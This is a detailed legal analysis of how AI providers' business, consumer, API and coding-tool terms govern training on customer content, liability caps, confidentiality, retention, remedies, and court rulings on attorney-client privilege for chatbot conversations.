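OpenAI's ban on using customer content to improve models also covers beta features, since they are part of the services, but a customer who tries one can lose most of its other protection. In both the May 2025 agreement and the April 2026 government version, OpenAI accepts no liability for anything connected with a beta service, "despite anything to the contrary". It also warns that such features have not gone through the same security measures and auditing. ConductAtlas (2026) found the liability exclusion in the standard agreement as captured on 19 August.

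The service terms of 13 November 2026, which override the main agreement, also give no assurance that content in a beta service "will be secure or not lost or damaged". The May 2025 definition of a beta service included anything labelled alpha, beta, preview, early access or evaluation. An administrator who enables a preview for the whole workspace therefore puts everyone's use of that feature under the part of the contract where OpenAI owes no damages.

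### A customer's own model

Some customers want a model trained on their content. A letting agency, for example, might fine-tune a model on 5,000 of its past letters so that new drafts match its style. This is training in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI does it to provide a service the customer ordered.

The standard clause does not mention this case, so it has to fall under "provide Customer with the Services". The government version explicitly exempts "fine-tuning, embeddings, and similar activities" that OpenAI carries out solely for the customer's benefit and use. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which software can use to find similar passages.) Google Cloud's reference to the customer's instruction has the same effect.

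How the finished model is used matters more than the label. On its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI promises that fine-tuned models are for the customer's "use alone", and that it will not serve them to other customers or use them to train other models. Without the promise about training other models, OpenAI could train its next general model on text generated by the agency's model, and the agency's letters would indirectly influence a public product. In a version updated on 8 January, OpenAI (2026) repeats the shorter commitment that nobody else may use a custom model.

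The terms also restrict business customers, who may not use OpenAI's output to develop a model that competes with OpenAI. They may, however, use it to tune OpenAI's own models and to build classifiers or similar tools that they keep in-house. The penalties for breaking the two restrictions differ (see the liability clauses below).

### Confidentiality and data protection duties

If customer content is confidential information, the provider owes a duty of confidentiality in addition to the ban on using the content for improvement. OpenAI stated in its standard agreement of May 2025 that "Confidential Information includes Customer Content", and the government version of April 2026 has the same sentence. The standard agreement now in force very probably keeps it, but a customer should confirm this in its own copy, because a lot of money can depend on it.

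Whoever receives confidential information may use it only to exercise its rights and fulfil its obligations under the agreement, must take reasonable measures to protect it, and may not disclose it to outsiders except as the agreement allows. Unauthorised training would break the limit on use, even if no outsider saw the content. The duty of confidentiality excludes information that is already public, that OpenAI already had, or that it received legitimately from someone else. A published press release that the agency pastes into ChatGPT is customer content, but the duty does not cover it.

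The government version lists confidentiality among the provisions that survive termination, but the May 2025 standard version did not. Neither version listed the ban on using customer content for improvement. These omissions hardly matter for most content, because OpenAI must delete it within 30 days, but they could matter for abusive content that OpenAI keeps. A former customer would then have to rely on the surviving intellectual property clause, which gives OpenAI only the rights reasonably necessary to deliver the services.

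The data processing addendum adds that OpenAI may process personal data only to deliver the services and on the customer's instructions. Where California's privacy law applies, OpenAI may not combine this data with personal data from other customers or from its own dealings with individuals, unless the law permits it or the customer directs it for a permitted purpose. This restriction is a serious obstacle to training because training sets normally mix material from many sources.

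The addendum covers personal data, such as the tenant's name and medical history. Trade secrets such as the agency's pricing formula or source code are not personal data, so only the main agreement can protect them.

### Audits

Customers cannot easily tell whether a provider has trained on their content. A model comes with no list of its training data, and a phrase that resembles the agency's letters could have come from somewhere else. Audits are the main contractual tool for finding out, but they have limits.

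OpenAI says that its practices align with several recognised standards, including SOC 2 Type 2, under which an independent auditor tests a company's controls over a period of time. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer may request the latest reports from audits of security policies, procedures and controls once a year, and must keep them confidential. A report that OpenAI restricts access to stored business data is useful evidence, because someone assembling a training set would need that access, but it does not show that an auditor checked a training set for business content.

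The addendum comes closer by allowing a customer to inspect whether OpenAI is handling personal data as agreed. The customer must make a reasonable written request and pay for the inspection, which is allowed only to the extent that data protection law requires, once a year and with minimal disruption. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead. Few small businesses would commission an inspection on these terms. A company whose content contains no personal data has no right to one.

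OpenAI must also notify customers of a "Personal Data Breach". The standard addendum requires notice without undue delay, and the government version requires it within 72 hours. The definition covers only breaches of security. If OpenAI's own staff mistakenly copied business chats into a training set, the company could argue that its security had not failed and that this clause did not require it to tell anyone.

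### Deletion and zero retention

Deleting content early is a stronger safeguard than auditing it, because OpenAI cannot later train on a conversation it has deleted. How much control a customer has over deletion depends on the product.

| Product | How long OpenAI keeps content | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, with exceptions; some features store data for longer to do their work | Qualifying organisations can ask for zero data retention |
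| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat | The workspace owner can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| ChatGPT Business | Until the user deletes the chat | Users can delete their own chats |

The retention periods for ChatGPT come from a page on OpenAI's learning site. Under these defaults, years of an organisation's chats can accumulate on OpenAI's servers, and the company's promise not to train on them is the main thing keeping them out of a training set.

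With zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep eligible prompts and responses in its abuse logs. According to ConductAtlas' *API Data Retention and Zero Data Retention Option*, customers have to request the option, and it covers only eligible endpoints (the separate functions of the API) and qualifying uses. Features that rely on data from earlier requests, such as a searchable store of uploaded files, still need to keep that data. OpenAI also retains images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for review and reporting.

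The current standard agreement has the same 30-day deadline as the government version for deleting customer content after the contract ends, with the same exceptions, according to the copy that ConductAtlas captured on 19 August 2026. The addendum lets the customer ask for personal data to be returned instead of deleted. If the law requires OpenAI to keep any data, OpenAI must isolate it from other processing.

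### If OpenAI trains in breach

A customer that suspects a breach must first try to settle it informally. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer fills in a form and waits up to 60 days, during which either side can require a settlement conference. After that, either party can begin arbitration, in which a single arbitrator decides the case privately instead of a court. The party that starts arbitration pays all the filing fees. The current agreement also requires binding arbitration, including for disputes that arose before the customer signed.

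Class actions are not allowed, which matters because one mistaken training run could affect thousands of businesses, each with a small or unprovable loss. Under the May 2025 agreement, however, if 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers filed similar demands within 90 days, the arbitration service would handle them in batches of up to 50.

A customer would find it difficult to stop the training by going to court. The exception for court orders covers unauthorised use or abuse of the services and infringement of intellectual property, so a customer could use it if the training infringed its copyright, but not simply because OpenAI had broken its promise. Under the confidentiality section of the May 2025 agreement, the parties accepted that damages might be inadequate and a party could seek other relief, but only after a wrongful "disclosure". The training would be a wrongful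 use, but it would more clearly be a disclosure if the model later repeated the content to someone else. The customer could still ask the arbitrator for an order, though deleting a dataset is easier than removing a document's influence from a model.

Two separate limits restrict compensation. One excludes indirect damages, including lost profits, and the other caps each party's total liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. ConductAtlas found both limits in the current agreement and concludes that customers cannot recover lost profits. That conclusion is too strong if the current agreement keeps the exceptions that appear in both the May 2025 agreement and the government version.

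The exclusion of lost profits does not apply to a breach of confidentiality, a breach by OpenAI of its security measures, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A breach of the ban on using customer content to improve models is not on that list. To recover lost profits, the customer therefore needs to show that OpenAI also breached confidentiality, which is why it matters that customer content counts as confidential information.

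The cap has fewer exceptions, which are gross negligence, wilful misconduct, duties to indemnify (cover the cost of third-party claims) and the customer's duty to pay its bills. It still applies to an ordinary breach of confidentiality.

A hypothetical manufacturer pays OpenAI $5,000 a month, and one of its engineers checks an unreleased design in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains on the chat in breach of contract, the next model reveals the design to a competitor, and the manufacturer loses $2 million in profits. If the manufacturer could prove all this, its position under the wording of those clauses would be as follows.

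| How the training happened | Are lost profits recoverable? | Most it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| By mistake, with a design that was secret | Yes, as a breach of confidentiality | $60,000 |
| By mistake, with a design already public | No | Direct losses, up to $60,000 |
| Deliberately, or through gross negligence | Yes | The full $2 million |
| In a beta feature | No | Nothing |

If a faulty filter let business chats into a consumer dataset, which is the most likely case, the manufacturer would recover 3% of its loss. A developer that had spent $200 on the API over the year could recover at most $200. The cap counts only money already paid, so a customer in its first month could recover very little, even if it had committed to a large annual spend. OpenAI would owe much more if it deliberately ignored its promise, because the cap does not apply to deliberate misconduct.

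The agreement treats the customer's own breach differently. If the manufacturer used OpenAI's output to train a competing model, OpenAI could claim indirect damages without showing a breach of confidentiality, because the exclusion of those damages doesn't apply when the customer breaches the restrictions placed on it. The same cap would apply to that claim unless the conduct was grossly negligent or wilful, and deliberately training a competing model might well qualify.

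The terms are also unbalanced on third-party claims. Suppose OpenAI wrongly trained on the letting agency's files and the tenant sued OpenAI over her medical details. The May 2025 agreement made the customer cover OpenAI's costs from any third-party claim "related to" customer content, with no cap. Read literally, that clause would make the agency pay for OpenAI's mistake. It has no exception for OpenAI's own breach, though an arbitrator might well refuse to let OpenAI profit from one. The government version removes this indemnity and replaces arbitration with the dispute procedures in federal contract law.

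A customer's most dependable remedy may be to terminate the agreement. The May 2025 agreement allowed this if OpenAI failed to fix a material breach within 30 days of written notice. A customer that terminated for this reason did not have to pay the rest of any minimum commitment at once, as it otherwise would have. It is debatable whether deleting the dataset would "fix" wrongful training if OpenAI continued to offer the model.

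Where California's privacy law applies, the addendum gives customers another way to stop the use of personal data. If a customer reasonably believes that OpenAI is breaking the rules, the two sides must try to resolve the problem together. If that fails, the customer can tell OpenAI in writing to stop processing the affected data, and OpenAI must do so. The procedure does not provide compensation.

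### Software built on someone else's model

Many businesses use AI through a scheduling, accounting or property-management product whose vendor sends requests to an AI laboratory's model through the API, and they never sign a contract with the laboratory. Software vendors reserve the right to improve their products with customers' content, or to train on it after removing identifying details, more often than AI laboratories do.

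If the letting agency uses such a product, the software vendor is OpenAI's customer and the agency's staff are end users. OpenAI makes its promise to the vendor, which can lift the ban by opting in. The agency cannot enforce the promise, because both the May 2025 agreement and the government version rule out third-party rights. The tenant has no contractual claim against OpenAI either.

The laboratory's promise also does not restrict the vendor's own use of customer data. A vendor whose contract lets it train on its customers' data can still accurately advertise that OpenAI does not. OpenAI needs its business customer's permission to de-identify data, but a vendor whose own terms already include that permission could strip the names from thousands of housing disputes and fine-tune a model on the rest.

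OpenAI would keep that fine-tuned model for the vendor's use alone, as promised. But the vendor could still offer it to every letting agency that buys the software, including competitors of the agency whose letters helped train it. To prevent this, the agency needs a contract that bars the vendor from using its content for training or improvement and from opting in to training by the laboratory.

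## Which terms apply in borderline cases

If the letting agency's employee pastes the tenant's letter into her own ChatGPT Plus account instead of the agency's Enterprise account, OpenAI receives it under its consumer terms, even though the task is the same and she pays for her plan. OpenAI may then train on the letter unless she has opted out. The agency's agreement with OpenAI covers only the agency's own accounts.

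The applicable terms depend on the account through which content reaches the provider and the contract attached to that account, so payment and business purpose are not reliable guides. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, effective 8 October 2025, the commercial terms do not cover any use of Claude.ai or Claude Pro "for individuals or entities". A company that buys one Claude Pro subscription for its office is therefore on consumer terms, and a hobbyist with an API key is on commercial terms.

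Product names can also mislead customers about which terms apply. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* (2025), a superseded set of terms last modified on 18 December 2025, put the product's "Business Edition" under Google's general Terms of Service plus additional terms, while the Standard Edition was a Google Cloud service with different terms. The additional terms may have restricted training, but Business Edition customers could not assume that Google Cloud's promise applied to them.

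A few services add a condition of their own, such as whether billing is active, where the user lives or who owns the code.

### Personal accounts at work

When staff use personal accounts for work, their employer loses the ban on training and has no data processing addendum for the content they enter. It also cannot set a retention period or delete the chats when someone leaves. Its enterprise licence does not cover this content, because it never passed through the licensed account.

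The employee also takes a risk. Anyone who submits text to Claude under the consumer terms promises Anthropic that they have all the rights and permissions needed to submit it, and agrees to cover Anthropic's losses if they break the terms. If the agency never allowed the employee to share tenants' letters, she may have broken that promise.

The figures on how often workers use non-corporate accounts for work come from companies that sell monitoring software. One of them, Cyberhaven, reported in 2024 that roughly three-quarters of workplace ChatGPT use went through such accounts, based on the activity of about three million workers. Many employers have bought business plans since then, so the share may well have fallen. Companies that install monitoring software may also differ from those that don't. The figure does not measure how many of these workers had opted out of training, so it cannot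 be used to estimate how much company material OpenAI was free to train on.

A business licence does not by itself stop employees from using personal accounts. In an article in The Stack about Anthropic's 2025 change of terms, Alistair Paterson, chief executive of Harmonic Security, described "a huge amount of inadvertent personal account use" even at organisations with enterprise licences. He also argued that the usual network security tools are not precise enough to stop it. Harmonic competes with the makers of those tools for security budgets, and his remark about personal accounts is an impression, not a measurement. It is still plausible, because an employee can open a personal and a company ChatGPT account in the same browser.

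### Accounts opened with a work email address

A personal account opened with a work email address does not automatically fall under the employer's contract, but using that address gives the employer a way to take the account over. Under the Terms of Use in effect since 1 January 2026, OpenAI may add such an account to the organisation's business account. OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also allows the company to tell the employer that the account exists. Once the employee joins the business account, its administrators can read her content.

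Anthropic has a similar clause, under which it notifies the user before linking her account to an organisation's enterprise account, unless the organisation is responsible for telling her or has already done so.

The same account can therefore move from consumer to business terms. Until it does, the provider may train on the chats, and linking the account later does not undo any training already done. Anthropic's clause does not specify which terms apply to the older chats after the switch. If an employee also used the account for private matters, an administrator may now be able to read about her divorce or her job applications.

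### Coding tools

A single coding tool can fall under different contracts, depending on how the developer signs in. Anthropic's *Data policies* for Claude Code, its coding agent, apply the consumer training setting to people who sign in with a Free, Pro or Max account. For Team, Enterprise and API customers, Anthropic does not train generative models on code or prompts unless the customer chooses to provide them for that purpose.

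According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, the sign-in method determines which data-handling policies apply to Codex. When someone signs in with ChatGPT, OpenAI applies its consumer terms or its business agreement, depending on the type of ChatGPT account.

A 2025 copy of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for Gemini CLI*, a command-line tool, says that whether Google trains on a developer's code "depends entirely on the type of auth method you use". A May 2026 copy of Google's document *Gemini CLI* still lists different terms for each sign-in method.

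| Tool | How the developer signs in | Does the provider train by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Free, Pro or Max account | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off |
| Claude Code | Team or Enterprise account, or API key | No |
| Codex | Personal ChatGPT account | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Codex | Business ChatGPT account, or API key | No |
| Gemini CLI | Personal Google account | Yes (2025) |
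| Gemini CLI | API key without billing | Yes, outside Europe |
| Gemini CLI | API key with billing, or Google Cloud | No |

The command-line version of Codex defaults to the ChatGPT sign-in when it finds no valid session. If a developer accepts this on a work laptop and signs in with her personal account, her employer's code falls under consumer terms, even if the employer has an API account she could have used.

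Anthropic may use feedback to improve its products, and its data policies do not limit this to consumer accounts. When a developer types "/bug" in Claude Code, the tool sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and Anthropic keeps the transcript for five years. A company can disable the command, and it is off by default for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The short "How is Claude doing?" survey records only a number, which Anthropic cannot use for training.

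### Google's Gemini API

API terms usually bar the provider from training on customers' content, but Google's Gemini API is an exception. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March 2026, restrict the API and AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, to "professional or business purposes", a restriction that earlier versions did not include. Yet when a developer uses either service without paying, Google uses the prompts and responses to improve its products and machine-learning technologies, including the products it sells to enterprises.

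Human reviewers may read this content after Google disconnects it from the developer's account. Google tells developers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information, and the terms give them no opt-out. These terms were still current on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

For paid use, Google promises not to use prompts or responses to improve its products. It handles them as a processor and logs them for a limited time to detect abuse and make legally required disclosures. Feedback and usage details, such as the number of tokens in each prompt, fall under separate controller-to-controller terms, which give Google more freedom to use them. A developer who connects the model to Google Search also lets Google store prompts and output for 30 days and use them to debug and test the systems behind that feature. On the paid tier, Google does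 this testing under its data processing addendum.

Whether use counts as paid depends on how the developer has set up billing, not on whether a particular request costs anything:

- AI Studio counts as paid, even when it is free, if the developer's account has access to a Google Cloud project with active billing or is a Workspace enterprise account.
- The API counts as paid only when the request goes through a project with active billing.

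Suppose a developer has one project with billing and another without. Google does not use her free experiments in AI Studio to improve its models, because her account has access to the billed project. But if she sends the same prompt through the API using the unbilled project, Google may use it for that purpose.

Google has changed its rule for what counts as paid use at least twice. Under the terms effective 14 May 2024, use counted as paid only when Google was charging for it. Under the terms effective 20 May 2025, a developer who activated a billing account brought all her use, including free use, under the paid data terms. The current version keeps roughly that rule for AI Studio, but for the API the rule applies to each project separately. A developer who turned on billing in 2025 and assumed that it covered everything may have an old project that the paid data terms no longer cover.

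Location can also change which terms apply. Google applies its paid data terms to free use as well for developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Developers elsewhere must use the paid services for any app they offer to people in those places.

### Defaults that depend on the plan

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where developers store and share code, distinguishes between individual and organisational plans for Copilot, its coding assistant. Since 24 April 2026, it has trained on data from people with the Free plan or the paid Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that the change does not affect Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise.

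The data include prompts, suggestions, snippets of code and the surrounding context. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories. But when a developer uses Copilot in a private repository, the tool has to read some of the code, and GitHub may train on that code.

For some employers, the owner of the code matters as well as the type of account. GitHub's announcement of the change also excludes interaction data from "enterprise-owned repositories", so a developer with a personal Pro plan should be outside the training programme when she works on her employer's enterprise repository. But GitHub's notice about its new terms describes the exclusion only by account type, so an employer might not want to rely on the announcement's broader wording. A small firm whose repositories do not belong to a GitHub enterprise has even less reason to assume that the exclusion applies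 to it.

Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless they have turned off training and obtained written approval in advance.

Atlassian, which makes the workplace programs Jira and Confluence, uses customers' data to improve its products by default, even though its customers are mostly organisations. The extent of this use depends on the customer's plan. The practice began on 17 August 2026, according to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*. Before then, the company used the data only to improve each customer's own experience.

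| Highest active plan | Metadata | In-app data, such as page text and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, with no opt-out | On, but an administrator can turn it off |
| Premium | On, with no opt-out | Off, but an administrator can turn it on |
| Enterprise | On, but an administrator can turn it off | Off, but an administrator can turn it on |

Atlassian defines "metadata" unusually broadly. It includes common phrases and topics, such as "vacation policy", extracted from searches and from conversations with its chatbot, Rovo. Atlassian leaves out rare material that might be unique to one customer, and de-identifies and aggregates the rest. Some of this would still count as customer content under most AI providers' terms. Only customers on the most expensive plan can refuse to let Atlassian use this metadata.

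An organisation's highest Atlassian plan, even if it is a trial, sets the rules for all its Atlassian products. For example, a company with Confluence Standard and Jira Premium gets the Premium defaults for both. If a customer downgrades from Enterprise, Atlassian gives it 30 days to review its settings, then turns metadata collection back on. Atlassian's data collection excludes government customers and those that must comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but includes schools and universities.

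### Apps built on an API

When someone uses a diary app built on OpenAI's API, the app maker's terms govern their use of it. OpenAI contracts with the maker, so it makes its promise not to train on the diary entries to the maker, not the user. Turning off training in a personal ChatGPT account has no effect on the app.

Whether the maker pays for the API can matter too. If the diary app runs on an unpaid Gemini API project outside Europe, Google may use the entries to improve its products. The maker would be ignoring Google's instruction not to submit personal information, but the diarist has no easy way to find out.

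For apps that run inside ChatGPT, by contrast, the user's or workspace's own agreement with OpenAI covers whatever the app sends back. If ChatGPT sends a user's request to a restaurant-booking app, that app's terms apply to the data it receives. OpenAI takes no responsibility for the data once the app has it, unless OpenAI owns the app.

However, OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), updated on 17 December 2025, allow the developer to use requests from ChatGPT only as necessary to respond to them, follow their instructions or comply with the law. Read literally, this bars the developer from training its own model on them, even if the app's privacy policy is more permissive. OpenAI sets no such limit when a person only uses her ChatGPT account to sign in to another website. Under its service terms of 13 November 2026, the other site's terms govern the information she shares that way.

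### Teachers and OpenAI Academy

Teachers can get a business-style ban on the use of their content for training, even if their school buys nothing. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (updated 1 January 2026) apply to ChatGPT for Teachers, which teachers sign up for themselves. OpenAI promises that it "will not use your Content to develop or improve the Services". This promise is stricter than the one in its standard business agreement, which makes an exception for customers who explicitly agree. As under its other terms, however, OpenAI may use feedback without restriction.

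The teacher accepts these terms on behalf of her school and confirms that it has authorised her to do so. The school can later take control of the account, read the content and cut off her access. She may use the account only for teaching. If she uses it to ask about her own tenancy dispute, the ban on training still applies to the conversation, but she breaks the terms and her employer may be able to read what she wrote. If the school has its own written agreement with OpenAI, that agreement applies instead.

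OpenAI's consumer terms and OpenAI Academy's own rules apply in the Academy, even to workspace accounts. An employee who pastes a real client file into an exercise therefore cannot rely on her employer's ban on using content to improve models. OpenAI may also tell her employer which courses she takes and whether she finishes them.

### A lawyer on a paid personal plan

If a lawyer who works alone uses Claude Pro to summarise a client's medical records, Anthropic's consumer terms apply, even though she pays for the plan and uses it only for work. If she is still on a trial, she breaks the terms, because Anthropic limits evaluation to personal, non-commercial use. Anthropic also excludes liability for direct and indirect losses, and caps any liability that remains at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more.

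Her professional duties are stricter than the contract. Under Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's July 2024 opinion on lawyers' use of generative AI, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before she enters information about the case into a self-learning tool, meaning one that may learn from what its users type. General permission in the small print of an engagement letter is not enough. She has to explain why she wants to use the tool and what could happen to the information, including the risk that it might reach other people. The opinion also advises lawyers to read a tool's terms and privacy policy, or to consult someone who has.

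The association's opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. But under this opinion, the training setting matters for professional ethics. Turning training off on Claude Pro greatly reduces the risk, though Anthropic can still train on conversations it flags for safety review. A file about an assault or a poisoning might well trigger a flag. The lawyer would be safer with a commercial account, or with the client's specific consent.

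### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

In February 2026 a US court considered for the first time whether attorney-client privilege protects a person's conversations with a chatbot. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026), FBI agents seized devices containing 31 documents that the defendant had generated with Claude. He was under investigation for securities fraud and had made the documents to prepare for meetings with his lawyers, who had not told him to use Claude.

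Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled for the prosecution on 10 February and gave his reasons in writing a week later. He rejected claims of attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. The work-product claim failed because the defendant's lawyers had not directed the work, according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections*.

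Anthropic's terms were a secondary reason the privilege claim failed. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, Judge Rakoff held that privilege requires a "trusting human relationship", which a user cannot have with an AI tool, and that this alone defeated the claim. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and answers, train on them and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. The defendant would therefore have lost on the first ground even under a contract that banned training.

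Judge Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality is open to criticism. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* points out that he did not consider whether opting out of training makes a conversation more confidential. Lawfare objects that he treated the privacy policy as decisive. Law firms store privileged documents with cloud companies without losing privilege, as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential.

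That comparison is persuasive for a user who has opted out, since the provider does little more with most conversations than process and store them. It is weaker when training is on, because a storage company does not normally use its customers' documents to build a product for everyone else. The possibility of disclosure to the authorities is a poor reason to distinguish the two, because business terms also allow the provider to comply with the law. By that reasoning, hardly any online service would be confidential.

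*Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided a week before Rakoff's written opinion, reached the opposite result, as the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* notes. The court protected AI-assisted material as work product. The litigant had no lawyer and had prepared the material herself for a civil case. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* compares the two decisions and highlights that the *Warner* court regarded the chatbot as a tool, not a person, and found no disclosure to an adversary.

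The cases conflict less than their results suggest. *Warner* concerned work-product protection, which a person usually loses by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will see it. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose, because sharing a communication with almost any outsider can be enough. A provider's right to train on a conversation therefore matters more for privilege than for work product. Neither decision binds other courts.

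Commentators disagree about how far a business plan would help. AI Law Wiki suggests that courts may treat enterprise tools with confidentiality promises differently, while Bloomberg Government argues that the reasoning in *Heppner* extends to some enterprise services that non-lawyers use to ask legal questions. Bloomberg Government's reading fits Rakoff's first ground better, because a chatbot is not a lawyer even under a stricter contract. A business plan would mainly help where a lawyer is already involved and the only dispute is whether using the tool gave up confidentiality. A client who wants to use AI to prepare for a meeting would do better to ask the lawyer to direct the work first. Courts have long extended privilege to accountants and other helpers whom a lawyer needs to give advice, and *Heppner* does not rule out treating a chatbot the same way.

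## What "develop or improve" means in a contract

The contracts describe permitted uses in broad verbs, so knowing which contract applies doesn't settle what a provider may do. OpenAI's consumer terms let it use content to "develop, and improve" its services, and its business agreement bars it from using customer content to "develop or improve" them. Both took effect on 1 January 2026, and neither sentence mentions training. If improving a service includes training the model behind it, the consumer permission and the business ban are both broad. If it doesn't, OpenAI needs some other basis for training on consumers' chats, and its business customers have less protection than they think. Whether it does is a question of contract law, separate from the rules some privacy statutes set for using personal data to improve services.

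### Five verbs and three objects

Contracts commonly use the verbs "provide", "maintain", "improve", "develop" and "train". The first four state a purpose. "Train" names a technique, adjusting a model's parameters, which can serve any of those purposes. For example, OpenAI trains to provide a service when it fine-tunes a private model that the letting agency has ordered, and an email company trains to maintain one when it retrains its spam filter because spammers have changed their wording.

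A ban on training and a ban on improvement therefore prohibit different things. Read literally, a ban on training would stop OpenAI from building the agency's private model, but not from testing its next model on the agency's letters. A ban on improvement would do the reverse.

The four purposes have no sharp boundaries between them. Suppose the agency's chatbot sometimes reads 3/4 in a British letter as 4 March instead of 3 April. Answering an employee's question about a notice period is providing the service. If an update caused the date error, fixing it is maintenance. Making the chatbot read dates better than it ever did is improvement, and building a new product that tracks notice deadlines is development.

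The difference between maintenance and improvement depends on how well the service is supposed to work. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". By that standard, a fix that makes the service match its documentation again looks like maintenance, and anything more looks like improvement.

Each verb also has an object, and the object can matter more than the verb.

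| What the provider may improve or develop | Who benefits | Example using the agency's letters |
|---|---|---|
| The services the customer receives | That customer | Better search results in the agency's own files |
| "Our services" | All the provider's customers, including rival agencies | A shared model that drafts better letters |
| "Other products and services" | Buyers of products that may not exist yet | A new tool that predicts which tenants will dispute their rent |

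Anthropic's consumer terms extend to other products, while OpenAI's cover only its services for individuals. A ChatGPT user could therefore argue that OpenAI may not use her chats to improve the API it sells to businesses. OpenAI would answer that the same model can power both ChatGPT and the API, and that the opt-out paragraph refers to training "our models" without limiting which ones. That answer is reasonable for a shared model, but it would be harder to defend for a model OpenAI sold only to businesses.

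### The argument from "improve" to "train"

The case for reading a permission to improve as a permission to train has four premises:

1. The contract lets the provider use content to improve its services.
2. The model is part of those services.
3. A better model makes the services better.
4. Training on users' content is a way of using it to make the model better.

It follows that the provider may train on the content unless another term prevents it.

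OpenAI's consumer terms support the premise that the model is part of the service. They forbid users to reverse engineer the "underlying components of our Services, including our models". Their paragraph about machine learning also describes OpenAI's efforts to "improve our Services to make them more accurate", and a chatbot's accuracy depends largely on its model. The premise is weaker for, say, an accounting program that had no AI features when the customer signed up. A model that the vendor later built from customers' invoices would look more like a new product, which a permission to "improve" might not cover.

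"To improve" describes what the provider is trying to do, so it also covers training that is meant to improve a model but makes it worse, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in April 2025.

Companies describe training as improvement when they address their users. Anthropic's *Updates to Our Consumer Terms* (2025) says that sharing chats would "help future Claude models improve at skills like coding". Figma, which makes design software, emailed customers in 2024 about a setting for AI training and described its new terms as letting it use their content "to improve AI features". Because customers read this wording, it is some evidence of what an ordinary reader would understand by "improve", although both companies had a reason to choose an attractive word.

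The argument is even stronger for "develop". OpenAI's consumer terms forbid people to use its output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and the May 2025 business agreement had a similar rule. This restriction would be nearly worthless if developing a model did not include training it. Courts usually assume that a word has the same meaning throughout a contract, so if OpenAI argued that its promise not to use customer content to "develop" services still allowed training, it would undermine its own protection against competitors.

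### Old clauses

One objection is that many improvement clauses are older than generative AI, so the customers who accepted them could not have had it in mind. National Law Review's *From “Service Improvement” to AI Exploitation* (2026) reports that people in the software business often understood the usual wording to cover debugging, security monitoring and making a program run faster, and warns that it may now be read to authorise training.

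The objection is somewhat persuasive for a contract signed in 2015 and never revised, but not for OpenAI's consumer terms, which date from 2026 and contain an opt-out from training. Even for older contracts, it can go too far. Software companies trained spam filters and search rankings on customers' data long before ChatGPT, so training as such was foreseeable. Generative models differ because they can repeat what they learned. Venable's *Contracting for AI Model Training* points out that a model shared between customers may reproduce one customer's confidential material for another. A customer with an old contract would do better to argue that it never accepted this risk than that it never accepted any machine learning.

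Some older contracts limit which data the vendor may use for improvement, instead of limiting what counts as improvement. Terms.Law's *Figma and Salesforce Sued Over AI Training Data* (2025), a legal blog post, describes a common arrangement in which the vendor uses customer data to provide the service and uses only logs and usage statistics to improve it. The meaning of "improve" then hardly matters for the customer's documents, because the vendor has no right to use them for improvement of any kind.

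### Confidentiality

A duty of confidentiality may limit how the provider uses content more specifically than a general permission to improve does. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (the version online on 23 November 2026, which shows no effective date) treat customer content as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use it only to "exercise its rights and perform its obligations" under the contract.

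With wording like this, the objection can become circular. If the contract also gives the provider a right to improve its services, using confidential material for improvement is an exercise of that right, so the duty of confidentiality does not settle whether improvement includes training. A duty that limited use to providing the service would help the customer more, because it would conflict with the right to improve and the customer could argue that the duty should prevail.

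Limits on disclosure do not have this problem. Permission to use a document does not include permission to show it to outsiders. If a model trained on the agency's pricing formula reveals the formula to a rival, the provider has disclosed it, whatever "improve" means. A court could read the two clauses together as allowing only training without this risk, such as training a model that sorts letters by topic and never writes text.

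None of this helps consumers much, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms contain no duty to keep conversations confidential.

### Contracts that name training separately

Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models* reports that vendors increasingly ask for express rights to train as well as to improve. A customer might argue that vendors wouldn't need to ask for training rights if "improve" already included training.

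A contract can let a company use customer content to improve its services without letting it train models on that content. Anthropic's consumer terms effective 3 February 2024, since superseded, allowed the company to use people's prompts and Claude's answers to "provide, maintain, and improve the Services" and to develop other products. In the next sentence, Anthropic promised not to train on any of this material that was not publicly available, except for feedback and content flagged for safety review.

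On one reading, Anthropic regarded improvement and training as different activities. The contract does show that "improve" can cover plenty without training, including evaluation and debugging. A court reading another contract that mentions only improvement could therefore give the word an effect without including training.

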